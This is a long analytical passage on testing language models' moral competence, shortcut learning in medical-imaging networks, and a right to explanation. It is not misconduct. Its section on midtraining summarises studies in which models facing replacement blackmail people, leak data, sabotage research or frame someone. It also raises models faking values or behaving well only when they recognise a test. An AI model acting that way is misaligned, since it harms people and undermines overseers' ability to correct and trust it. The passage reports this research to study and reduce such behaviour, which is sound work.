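Julia Haas and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, proposed tests of this kind for language models in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026). UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine, describes the paper through its co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper shows moral performance without moral competence. May notes that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to the New York Times ethics column's, but he thinks this shows only that the advice sounds plausible.

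Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to measuring competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the first, the facsimile problem, as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data includes most of the standard test questions and much commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions that models can't have seen, designed so that a model that guesses the expected answer will get them wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and an unusual set of family relationships.

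The second obstacle is moral multidimensionality, which means that many considerations interact and that whether something matters depends on the context. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party. The day of the week, on the other hand, makes no difference to whether the lie is wrong. The researchers suggest writing each question with a range of details, some relevant and some not, that testers can swap in and out.

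This also helps with the facsimile problem. A question with 20 details, each with two possible values, has more than a million versions, and no model will have seen them all. A model that responded correctly across a large random sample would have learned something more general than a list of answers. What it learned might still be an imitation of how people usually respond, but the more varied the new cases, the less that matters for predicting what the model will do.

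The third obstacle is pluralism, which the survey on anthropomorphism describes as a model's tendency to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. UAB Reporter stresses that morality itself varies between cultures and areas of life. A clever test can't remove this obstacle, and Haas and colleagues think an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures may be needed.

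They also want testers to repeat each question in different words and formats, because these changes can alter a model's answers. In one case, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

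### What existing tests leave out

Most existing tests were not designed to measure competence. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference such as crowd workers' answers. Only 28 checked whether models were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

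The survey found that 33 papers asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts. Researchers could test this by adapting the hint tests used for chains of thought.

Snoswell and colleagues object mainly to what they call moral packaging. A typical test case is a short story from which somebody has already removed nearly all the irrelevant details. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then grading it on the rest. Only one of the 69 papers gave models raw information and left them to find the morally relevant parts. The bank's language model has to find those parts whenever it reads forty pages of statements and letters.

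Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so Snoswell and colleagues would rather judge whether a model is reasonable than whether it matches a correct answer. They say a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons that are really its own, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes.

### When nobody points out the relevant features

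Kilov, Hendy and colleagues split moral competence into five abilities and tested them separately in *Discerning What Matters* (2026). They asked six language models to list the morally relevant features of a case, divide 100 points among them by importance, say why each mattered, reach an overall judgement, and name any further information they would want. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers chose the best human answer for each case.

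In the first experiment, they took 12 cases from published research. About 590 people compared the answers in pairs and said which was better on each of the five abilities. From these comparisons, the researchers estimated a number β for each model, such that

P(model's answer beats the human answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for picking out the relevant features, so its answer would win about 58 per cent of the time. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five abilities.

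The researchers suspected that the published cases made the task too easy, because their wording pointed out what mattered and the models might have seen them in training. For a second experiment, they took 12 cases from an unpublished collection of true-to-life stories and removed morally loaded language. They also added answers from professional philosophers. The table converts the significant results for picking out relevant features into estimated chances of beating the human answer:

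| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek Chat | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse than the public at judging how important the features were. But no model was significantly worse at giving reasons for the features it had listed or at combining them into a conclusion. So the models' main weakness was in noticing which features mattered, and a test that supplies those features would not detect this weakness.

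The differences are modest, since even Claude's answer would beat the human one about two times in five. The two experiments also compared the models with different human answers, so better human answers to the new cases could explain part of the change. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five abilities. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with such cases, or the raters couldn't recognise when it did, which would make their ratings of the models less informative too.

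### Listing what matters and acting on it

Those six models are now old. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 short moral cases. They asked each model to list the relevant features of a case, then asked again with distractions added: an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details, or someone else's chat history.

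A program compared the lists by turning their text into long rows of numbers and measuring how closely these pointed in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on average, depending on the model. Lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged 0.80 to 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but seemed to have little effect on what the features were.

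This result is encouraging, given the older models' weakness, but the measure is coarse. Two lists could score highly even if one omitted the feature that should decide the case. As the researchers point out, a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. The prompt also told the models to look for morally relevant features, and a loan application doesn't include that instruction.

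A list of features is also only a set of stated reasons, so researchers have to look at a model's decisions to find out whether it acts on them. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, for example about a foul smell, before moral questions. When one option was clearly better, unpleasant stories made one small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. People may be affected similarly. In some experiments, they were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower and more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls, though critics question such findings.

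Larger models can be unstable too. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three simulated jobs, each with a dilemma in which either choice was defensible. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant where a leak is developing, and its instructions are to wait for legal review. In another, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. In the third, it must decide how much to tell a bank's customer about the bank's use of data. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times.

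The models often responded sensibly to what was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it cost very little, and in 2 per cent when it cost half the customer's pension. But rewording a dilemma without changing its facts sometimes reversed a model's decision. For eight of the nine models, how often the model took a given action differed by more than 50 percentage points between two wordings at the same level of seriousness, and the largest difference was 99 points.

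Three of these models, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, were also among the eight that listed much the same features despite distractions. Their largest differences between wordings were 97, 86 and 55 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cases and different kinds of change, but it suggests that a model's behaviour can vary even when the features it lists as important stay much the same.

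Models also sometimes failed to respond to a change that should have mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently chose to tell the customer about the bank's data policies, even after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer said he would rather read the policy online.

Three dilemmas are too little evidence for Libert and colleagues' conclusion that agents built on language models cannot yet be meaningfully aligned with human values. In the chemical leak dilemma, four models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on a combined measure of stability, sensible responses to rising stakes, decisiveness and correct choices in clear-cut versions. Rewording a dilemma can also change something relevant by accident, though only a large accidental change could explain a difference of 99 points. The results do show that we can learn little about what a model responds to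 from a single test with one wording.

### Is good behaviour enough?

Someone might object that good behaviour is all that matters. On this view, if a bank's model lends to the people who will repay and treats nobody unfairly, it doesn't matter what the model was responding to.

One reply is that this confuses the value of an act with what it reveals about the agent. The child pays a fair price whatever the shopkeeper's motives are, and we can ask about his motives without denying that. Arpaly points out that Kant didn't deny it. She rejects the cliché that Kantians care about motives while utilitarians care about results, because both can ask whether an act is desirable and whether the agent deserves credit for it.

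The objector can accept this and reply that nobody needs to give a loan model credit for its decisions. That seems right, and if someone can check a decision completely, its correctness may be all that matters. But people also use what they learn about an agent to decide how far to rely on it. Someone buying a loaf from Kant's shopkeeper needs only a fair price, but if she is thinking of leaving her savings with him, she has reason to ask why he has been honest, since customers may not always be watching him. A bank about to give a model its next 100,000 applications has the same reason to ask what the model's decisions depend on, and the applicants may have their own reasons to ask.

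## Why the right reasons matter for robustness

A model that has decided well for a year may do badly at a new branch, in a different hospital or during a recession. A robust model keeps deciding well when conditions change. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, meaning that the cases a model meets in use differ from those on which its developers trained and tested it. The argument that robustness depends on having the right reasons runs roughly as follows:

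1. A test covers only some of the conditions in which people will use a model.
2. Under those conditions, models with different operative reasons can get equally good results.
3. Under other conditions, the same models can make different decisions.
4. So good test results don't establish that a model will do well in use.

A model's results so far leave open whether it will succeed or fail in new conditions. Someone who knew the reasons that actually drive its decisions could often tell. If the model relies on whatever makes the answer right, and that stays the same in the new conditions, it should continue to succeed.

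Nobody tests anything under every condition, not even drugs or bridges. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often models that decide for different reasons get the same test results, and on how much their decisions differ under untested conditions.

### Two models and two hospitals

Imagine two models that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. One relies on signs of the disease in the lungs and diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly at every hospital. The other relies on a small mark that portable scanners leave in the corner of the image. At hospital A, staff use a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to walk to the X-ray department. Nearly all of these patients have pneumonia and few other patients do, so the mark matches the diagnosis in 95 per cent of cases. At hospital B, staff use whichever scanner is free, so the mark matches the diagnosis only half the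 time.

The mark is a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training and test data but isn't what makes the answer right. The table gives the number of correct diagnoses, assuming the other model's errors don't depend on the scanner.

| Patients | Model using the mark | Model using the real signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, mark matches the diagnosis (950) | 950 | 855 |
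| Hospital A, mark doesn't match (50) | 0 | 45 |
| Hospital A, everyone (1,000) | 950 | 900 |
| Hospital B, everyone (1,000) | 500 | 900 |

A tester at hospital A would choose the shortcut model, which makes 50 mistakes while the other model makes 100. The 50 patients it gets wrong are the only ones in her test who could expose the shortcut. If she looked at them separately, she would see that the shortcut model got none of them right and the other model got 45. But she would have to suspect the mark first, because the overall score shows only the number of mistakes.

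Testing more patients at hospital A wouldn't help. Even with 100,000, the shortcut model would still be right 95 per cent of the time, and she would only be more confident in the wrong choice. The 3/n bound has the same limitation.

Training can favour the shortcut too. Suppose half the patients at hospital A have pneumonia and a model can use both the mark and the signs. The two disagree for 140 patients in every 1,000. The mark is correct for 95 of these and the signs for 45, so the most accurate rule is to follow the mark every time. Learning the signs would therefore not help a training program minimise errors at hospital A. In reality the signs vary in strength, and an obvious case of pneumonia could outweigh a missing mark, so a trained network is likely to use both.

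Which model is better overall depends on where people use it. If more than one patient in nine comes from a hospital like B, the model that uses the real signs makes fewer mistakes.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured each network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

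Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than any NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. The researchers trained another network to tell the hospitals apart, and it misclassified only 14 of 30,450 images from the two. It often used a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

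A network can recognise the hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
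|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on the usual test, and the gap between that test and its results in Indiana was larger. The Indiana collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 could be due to chance, but the gap of 0.258 in the last row is much too large to be chance.

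Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers built detectors from an even worse mixture of images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced their approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, from a collection based on scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the NIH. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A tester who used held-out images from these sources would have had no cases that could expose the shortcut, whereas the tester at hospital A had 50.

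Networks trained to detect COVID-19 from X-rays lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues replaced the left-or-right marker on an image with one from a COVID-19 patient's X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. This is direct evidence that the marker was one of the reasons for the networks' predictions. A more carefully collected dataset, with all its images from one region of Spain, didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on it also did well on test images from the same dataset but badly on images from elsewhere.

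### The same score from different models

In these examples, the shortcut improves the test score, sometimes because the data contain somebody else's judgement. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was useful evidence in the test, but it would be missing if the model examined a patient before any doctor did.

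D'Amour and colleagues focus more on cases where the test can't separate good models from bad ones at all. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a network that names the object in a photograph. The copies had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights.

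On the standard test, the copies were right 75.9 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard scores gave little indication of which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated photographs. Even on the standard test, where the copies had nearly the same accuracy, two of them typically gave different answers for 16 per cent of the photographs.

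The researchers also tested a system, designed for hospitals, that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies performed similarly on photographs from the kinds of camera used in training, but their performance varied more on photographs from a kind not used in training. The test with the new kind of camera had 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample was unlikely to explain all of the extra variation.

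These experiments support the claim that models with the same test score can decide for different reasons, although they don't identify the reasons. If a bank retrains its model and gets the same score, it therefore can't assume the model is unchanged. Where several models tie, the bank can choose the one with better reasons without losing accuracy on the test. In the two-hospital example, by contrast, relying on the better reasons would have lowered accuracy at hospital A by five percentage points.

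### Shortcuts in more recent medical models

Larger models and more data haven't removed the problem. Pathologists now use foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue images and then adapted to particular diagnoses. Each medical centre stains its tissue slightly differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports tests of ten of these models. All ten strongly represented which centre an image came from, and the centre was easier to predict from a model's internal representation than the type of cancer was.

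*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, in which none of the 20 models was fully robust to differences between centres. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust.

A model can represent which centre an image came from without using that information to make a diagnosis, but there is evidence that the centre affects diagnoses too. When classifiers built on the ten tested models made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of other cancers from the same centre. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained classifiers on sets of slides with increasingly strong associations between centre and diagnosis, and found that information about the centre carried through to the diagnosis of whole slides. A standard statistical correction for differences between centres didn't consistently help.

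The data partly explain this. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a widely used public archive, has slides from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in the archive stands for one institution and one type of cancer. Anything in an image that reveals the site code therefore also reveals the type of cancer, just as the source of an image revealed the diagnosis in the early COVID-19 collections.

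Chatbots that accept images can also answer questions about an image without using it. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without showing them the images. On six widely used tests, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with images. They often described the missing image in detail. These descriptions were rationalisations, because a feature of an X-ray that a model never received can't have been the reason for its answer.

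The researchers then took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the questions from a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading models and scored more than 10 per cent higher than radiologists on average. It must have used clues in the wording of the questions and patterns in how people had put the test together.

This is strong evidence that high scores on such tests don't show that a model can read X-rays. It is weaker evidence about what models do when they have the image, since they may use it when it is there and guess only when it isn't. Some of the remaining accuracy is also luck, because guessing among five options gives the right answer a fifth of the time. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) partly addresses the problem of luck by testing models on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer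 without the image. Models still scored well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, though GPT-4o scored only 3.4 per cent, mostly because it correctly refused to answer.

### Teaching a language model why

A developer who wants a language model to behave well faces a similar problem to the tester at hospital A. She can train it on examples of good conduct, but several values would produce the same examples, and those values may lead to different conduct in situations the examples don't cover.

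Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favour affordable things, because they favour American things, or because they just like those cheeses. Before this training, each copy had been trained on a different set of artificial documents about the assistant's values. One set explained the preferences by affordability and the other by an attachment to America.

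Researchers call this extra stage midtraining because it comes between a model's general training on text and its training on examples of how to behave. After training on the same conversations about cheese, the copy that had read about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents seem to have influenced what the models learned from the cheese conversations. Copies that read the documents without those conversations expressed their values less consistently in new areas, so the documents alone don't account for how consistently the other copies did so.

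The researchers then tried the method on more serious behaviour. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the emails that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this through actions such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The documents explained why a model shouldn't act out of fear of being shut down and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The examples of good conduct that followed were short conversations that didn't involve a company, emails or tools. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies without the documents, on examples in which the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered.

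| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples came close to this result on their own. With the documents, the models also needed only a tenth to a sixtieth of the usual number of examples to reach a similar rate of misbehaviour.

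Three days later, Anthropic published related results on its own models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In the tests, a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations closely resembling the tests, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

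The researchers then produced new responses to such situations by instructing the assistant to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight. They removed this instruction before training the model on the responses. The assistant again always behaved well in them, but more often discussed its ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) cut it to about 1 per cent.

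The researchers got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of quite different conversations. In these, the user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule to achieve something worthwhile, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. When they skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

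The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations resembling the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model for which Anthropic had improved its methods. Training on similar situations had made the tests a worse guide to how the model behaved elsewhere. Good test results after training on advice are better evidence that a model has learned something general, because the advice conversations look so unlike the tests.

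### What these experiments leave open

The results are what one would expect if the models had acquired better operative reasons, but they don't prove it. The researchers trained the models on stated reasons and then measured conduct. In the work on Claude, "reasoning" meant the explanation a user sees, and the researchers turned off the model's extended private reasoning in the training examples. A model might learn to write conscientious explanations, which might then steer the rest of its response in the right direction. That would be useful, but it would stop working if the model decided before it wrote anything.

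The argument about X-rays also applies to these tests of conduct. A model could get the same results whether it cares about not harming people, has learned what a well-behaved AI does in a story about blackmail, or behaves well because it recognises a test. A test of moral competence would therefore also have to vary the morally relevant details.

A commenter on *model spec midtraining*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the cheese experiment and related tests, worried about models that already have a sense of who they are. Such a model might conclude from the documents that its developers want it to display certain values, and temporarily pretend to hold them. The researchers replied that they normally introduce the documents before a model has learned that it is an assistant. They made an exception for the email agent tests, to see whether the method would improve finished models. The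 worry therefore applies to those tests, which produced their most impressive results.

A model can know a value without acting on it. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes trying similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. The first models trained on documents could list the desired traits when asked about good principles, but they didn't reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between knowledge and behavior, since the models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least. Even so, their models gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

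Examples can also teach a shortcut. Google's researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote many examples of it doing so. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Every request in the training data was unclear, so a model that always asked did just as well as one that asked only when the request was unclear.

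Some of the improvement may also have come from more detailed guidance rather than from reasons. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of their document with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added explanations of why they exist, and a third added enough subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which a model twists a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6 per cent to zero with explanations and to 2 per cent with subrules. Explanations therefore seem to have an advantage, but understanding may not account for the whole effect, since plain subrules helped too.

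The advantage over training on written reasoning also shrank as the researchers added examples. By 80,000 examples, the most they used, the copies of Qwen3-32B trained on written reasoning had caught up. Both methods had brought misbehaviour close to zero, so the researchers could no longer tell from this test which was better. A harder test might reveal a difference. For now, the evidence favours explaining values mainly when good examples are scarce.

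OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a negative result from an experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and why they do so, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. After further training in reasoning, the copies differed in the expected way on multiple-choice questions much like the documents. They did not differ significantly on average in more realistic tests with tools, and in ordinary conversations the two sets of documents led to similar results. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better.

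This isn't a direct contradiction, because OpenAI deliberately left out later training on good behaviour, and Li and colleagues had found that documents work poorly without it. Google DeepMind's results fall in between. Example conversations improved its model on all the safety tests and documents improved it on most, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can make that behaviour carry over to more situations, but whether it does seems to depend heavily on the details.

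### Whether broader testing would be enough

If tests cover too few conditions, the obvious remedy is to test more of them and ignore the reasons. A single test at hospital B would have exposed the model that relied on the mark. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on images from a variety of hospitals. A supporter of outcome verification can add that people value the right reasons here only because they predict good results, so it makes sense to measure the results directly.

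If someone could test a model in every condition it would ever meet, knowing its reasons would indeed add nothing to her predictions. In practice she has to choose which conditions to test, and it is easy to miss the important ones. Suppose a shortcut holds at nine hospitals in ten. A tester who tries the model at five randomly chosen hospitals has a 59 per cent chance of missing every hospital where it fails:

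0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

She would need about 29 hospitals for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Testing thousands of patients at each hospital wouldn't reduce this number. If she knew that the model relied on the scanner's mark, she could call a hospital and ask whether it uses its portable scanners differently.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital and are still harmful. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. It would do well on X-rays from any hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung have already been treated, but it could miss a new emergency patient who has no tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks' reliance on patient positioning carried over from one collection of X-rays to the other. They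 concluded that shortcuts could also explain some of the performance that remained at new hospitals, and that external testing alone isn't enough.

A tester who knows about a possible shortcut may still have too few cases to check it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for removing shortcuts from trained models. In most of its data sets, each of the rarest groups had only two examples for choosing the best version of a corrected model. A version could get both right by luck, and results on these examples consistently overestimated the models' later performance. In the two-hospital example, the 50 informative patients would have been plenty, but at a hospital where the mark matched the diagnosis 99.8 per cent of the time, only two patients in 1,000 would have been informative.

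Some statistical methods are meant to predict how well a model will do on new cases before anyone knows the right answers, which would save much of this work. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares these methods and reports that they fail on data with strong shortcuts, where testers most need them, but work better on similar data without those shortcuts.

The best argument for broader testing is that people usually discover the reasons a model actually uses by testing it. DeGrave and colleagues learned about the markers by swapping them, and Asadi and colleagues learned about the clues in the questions by removing the images. Both groups measured only the models' outputs, but they designed their tests around an idea of what the model might be using. They might have learned very little from a thousand extra X-rays chosen without such an idea.

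Methods that look inside a model or explain its outputs are often unreliable, but researchers can use them to form hypotheses about what the model relies on, then test those hypotheses. DeGrave and colleagues did this, using maps of the image regions that most influenced the network to decide which parts to alter. A false hypothesis wastes only a test, while a correct one may reveal a failure that no one would otherwise have looked for.

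### When a good reason stops working

A model can also rely on the right reasons and still fail. A model that looks for signs of pneumonia in the lungs would miss many cases at a hospital whose patients come in on the first day of a fever, before the disease is visible on an X-ray. If a fault in a payment system made half the country pay its bills late one month, late payments would then be a poor reason to refuse anyone a loan. A shortcut, on the other hand, might keep working for decades if nobody changed the habits it depends on.

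DeGrave and colleagues considered whether something like this could explain their results. The COVID-19 X-rays from publications probably showed clear signs of the disease, whereas patients elsewhere were diagnosed by laboratory tests and may have had normal-looking lungs. A network that had learned the real signs would then do badly at the new hospitals, because some of the positive X-rays there would not show them. To test this, the researchers counted an X-ray from the Spanish collection as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The networks did no better, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

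It is hard to tell why a model has got worse without checking the reasons for its decisions. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered much of the same period but continued for another 11 months. We can't tell from these scores alone whether a shortcut had stopped working, the patients had changed or the first result had been lucky.

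The right reasons don't guarantee robustness, but they usually hold in more conditions than shortcuts do. Pneumonia fills parts of the lungs with fluid, which shows up on an X-ray in any hospital. A shortcut such as the link between pneumonia and portable scanners depends on how a hospital organises its wards, which a manager can easily change. Failures are also easier to foresee when people know what a model relies on. A doctor who knows that it uses signs in the lungs will expect it to miss early cases.

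This advantage is smaller in lending. Late payments and default usually both result from something else, such as a lost job or a badly planned budget, whereas pneumonia itself clouds the lung. The connection between late payments and default can also change with the economy or the law. A bank whose model relies only on sensible financial reasons is better off than one whose model relies on addresses, but it still has to keep checking whether its borrowers repay.

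## Why reasons matter for respect

Suppose the bank's model is accurate and stays accurate when conditions change. The bank uses it to refuse a loan to a woman who would have failed to repay. She can't complain that the bank was wrong about her or that its model is unreliable. But she may not know what counted against her or how to get a loan in future, and the bank may not know either.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares people who can't learn the reasons for a decision about them with Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The police arrest him without telling him the charge, he never learns the rules of the court, and he dies a year later. He couldn't have avoided punishment by obeying the law, and he can't appeal. Both complaints would be valid even if he had done something wrong.

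### Planning ahead and speaking up

On the theory of rights that Vredenburgh uses, a right limits what powerful people may do in order to protect an important interest at a bearable cost. Her argument has five steps:

1. People have an important interest in having a say in the rules they live under, planning around those rules, and getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. She calls this informed self-advocacy.
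2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in institutions that people can't avoid and where others have power over them.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably object to.
5. So people subject to such institutions have a right to explanations.

Vredenburgh uses "explanation" to mean the rules behind a decision, the reasons for having them, and what people generally need to do to get a better result. She doesn't think people usually need to know what moved the decider in their own case. One of her examples is Robodebt, an Australian program that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It averaged a person's yearly income over 26 fortnights. If a man earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, the program would treat him as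 having earned $1,000 every fortnight and demand back benefits he had been entitled to. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their own debts were mistaken.

Evidence of unfairness is sometimes enough for people to challenge a decision that nobody has explained to them. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in the United States and got none of them. Nobody explained the rejections, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father complained of discrimination to the federal agency responsible. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same evidence would not have known what to make of it.

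Cost is a more serious objection. If the bank sums up its network in a few simple rules, they will be wrong for some applicants. If it writes an accurate account for each applicant, it will spend a lot of money, and many applicants won't understand the account. Vredenburgh proposes combining simple rules with experts whom people can consult for free, like the caseworkers who help people claim benefits. An expert knows how the institution works and can notice patterns across many people's cases. When the stakes are high and people have no chance to learn how to satisfy the rules, she would sometimes forbid the opaque process.

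This answer works well for Robodebt, which followed one simple rule, but less well for the bank's network, which penalised late payments almost only in one district. Saying "late payments count against you" would mislead applicants from other districts, and an expert who had only that summary couldn't correct it.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that critics of this kind think such a right requires far more openness than anyone expects of service industries, public policy or even science. Some critics would rather have independent bodies establish that models are safe, as regulators do for drugs. Huang and Grote object that this leaves individuals with no role.

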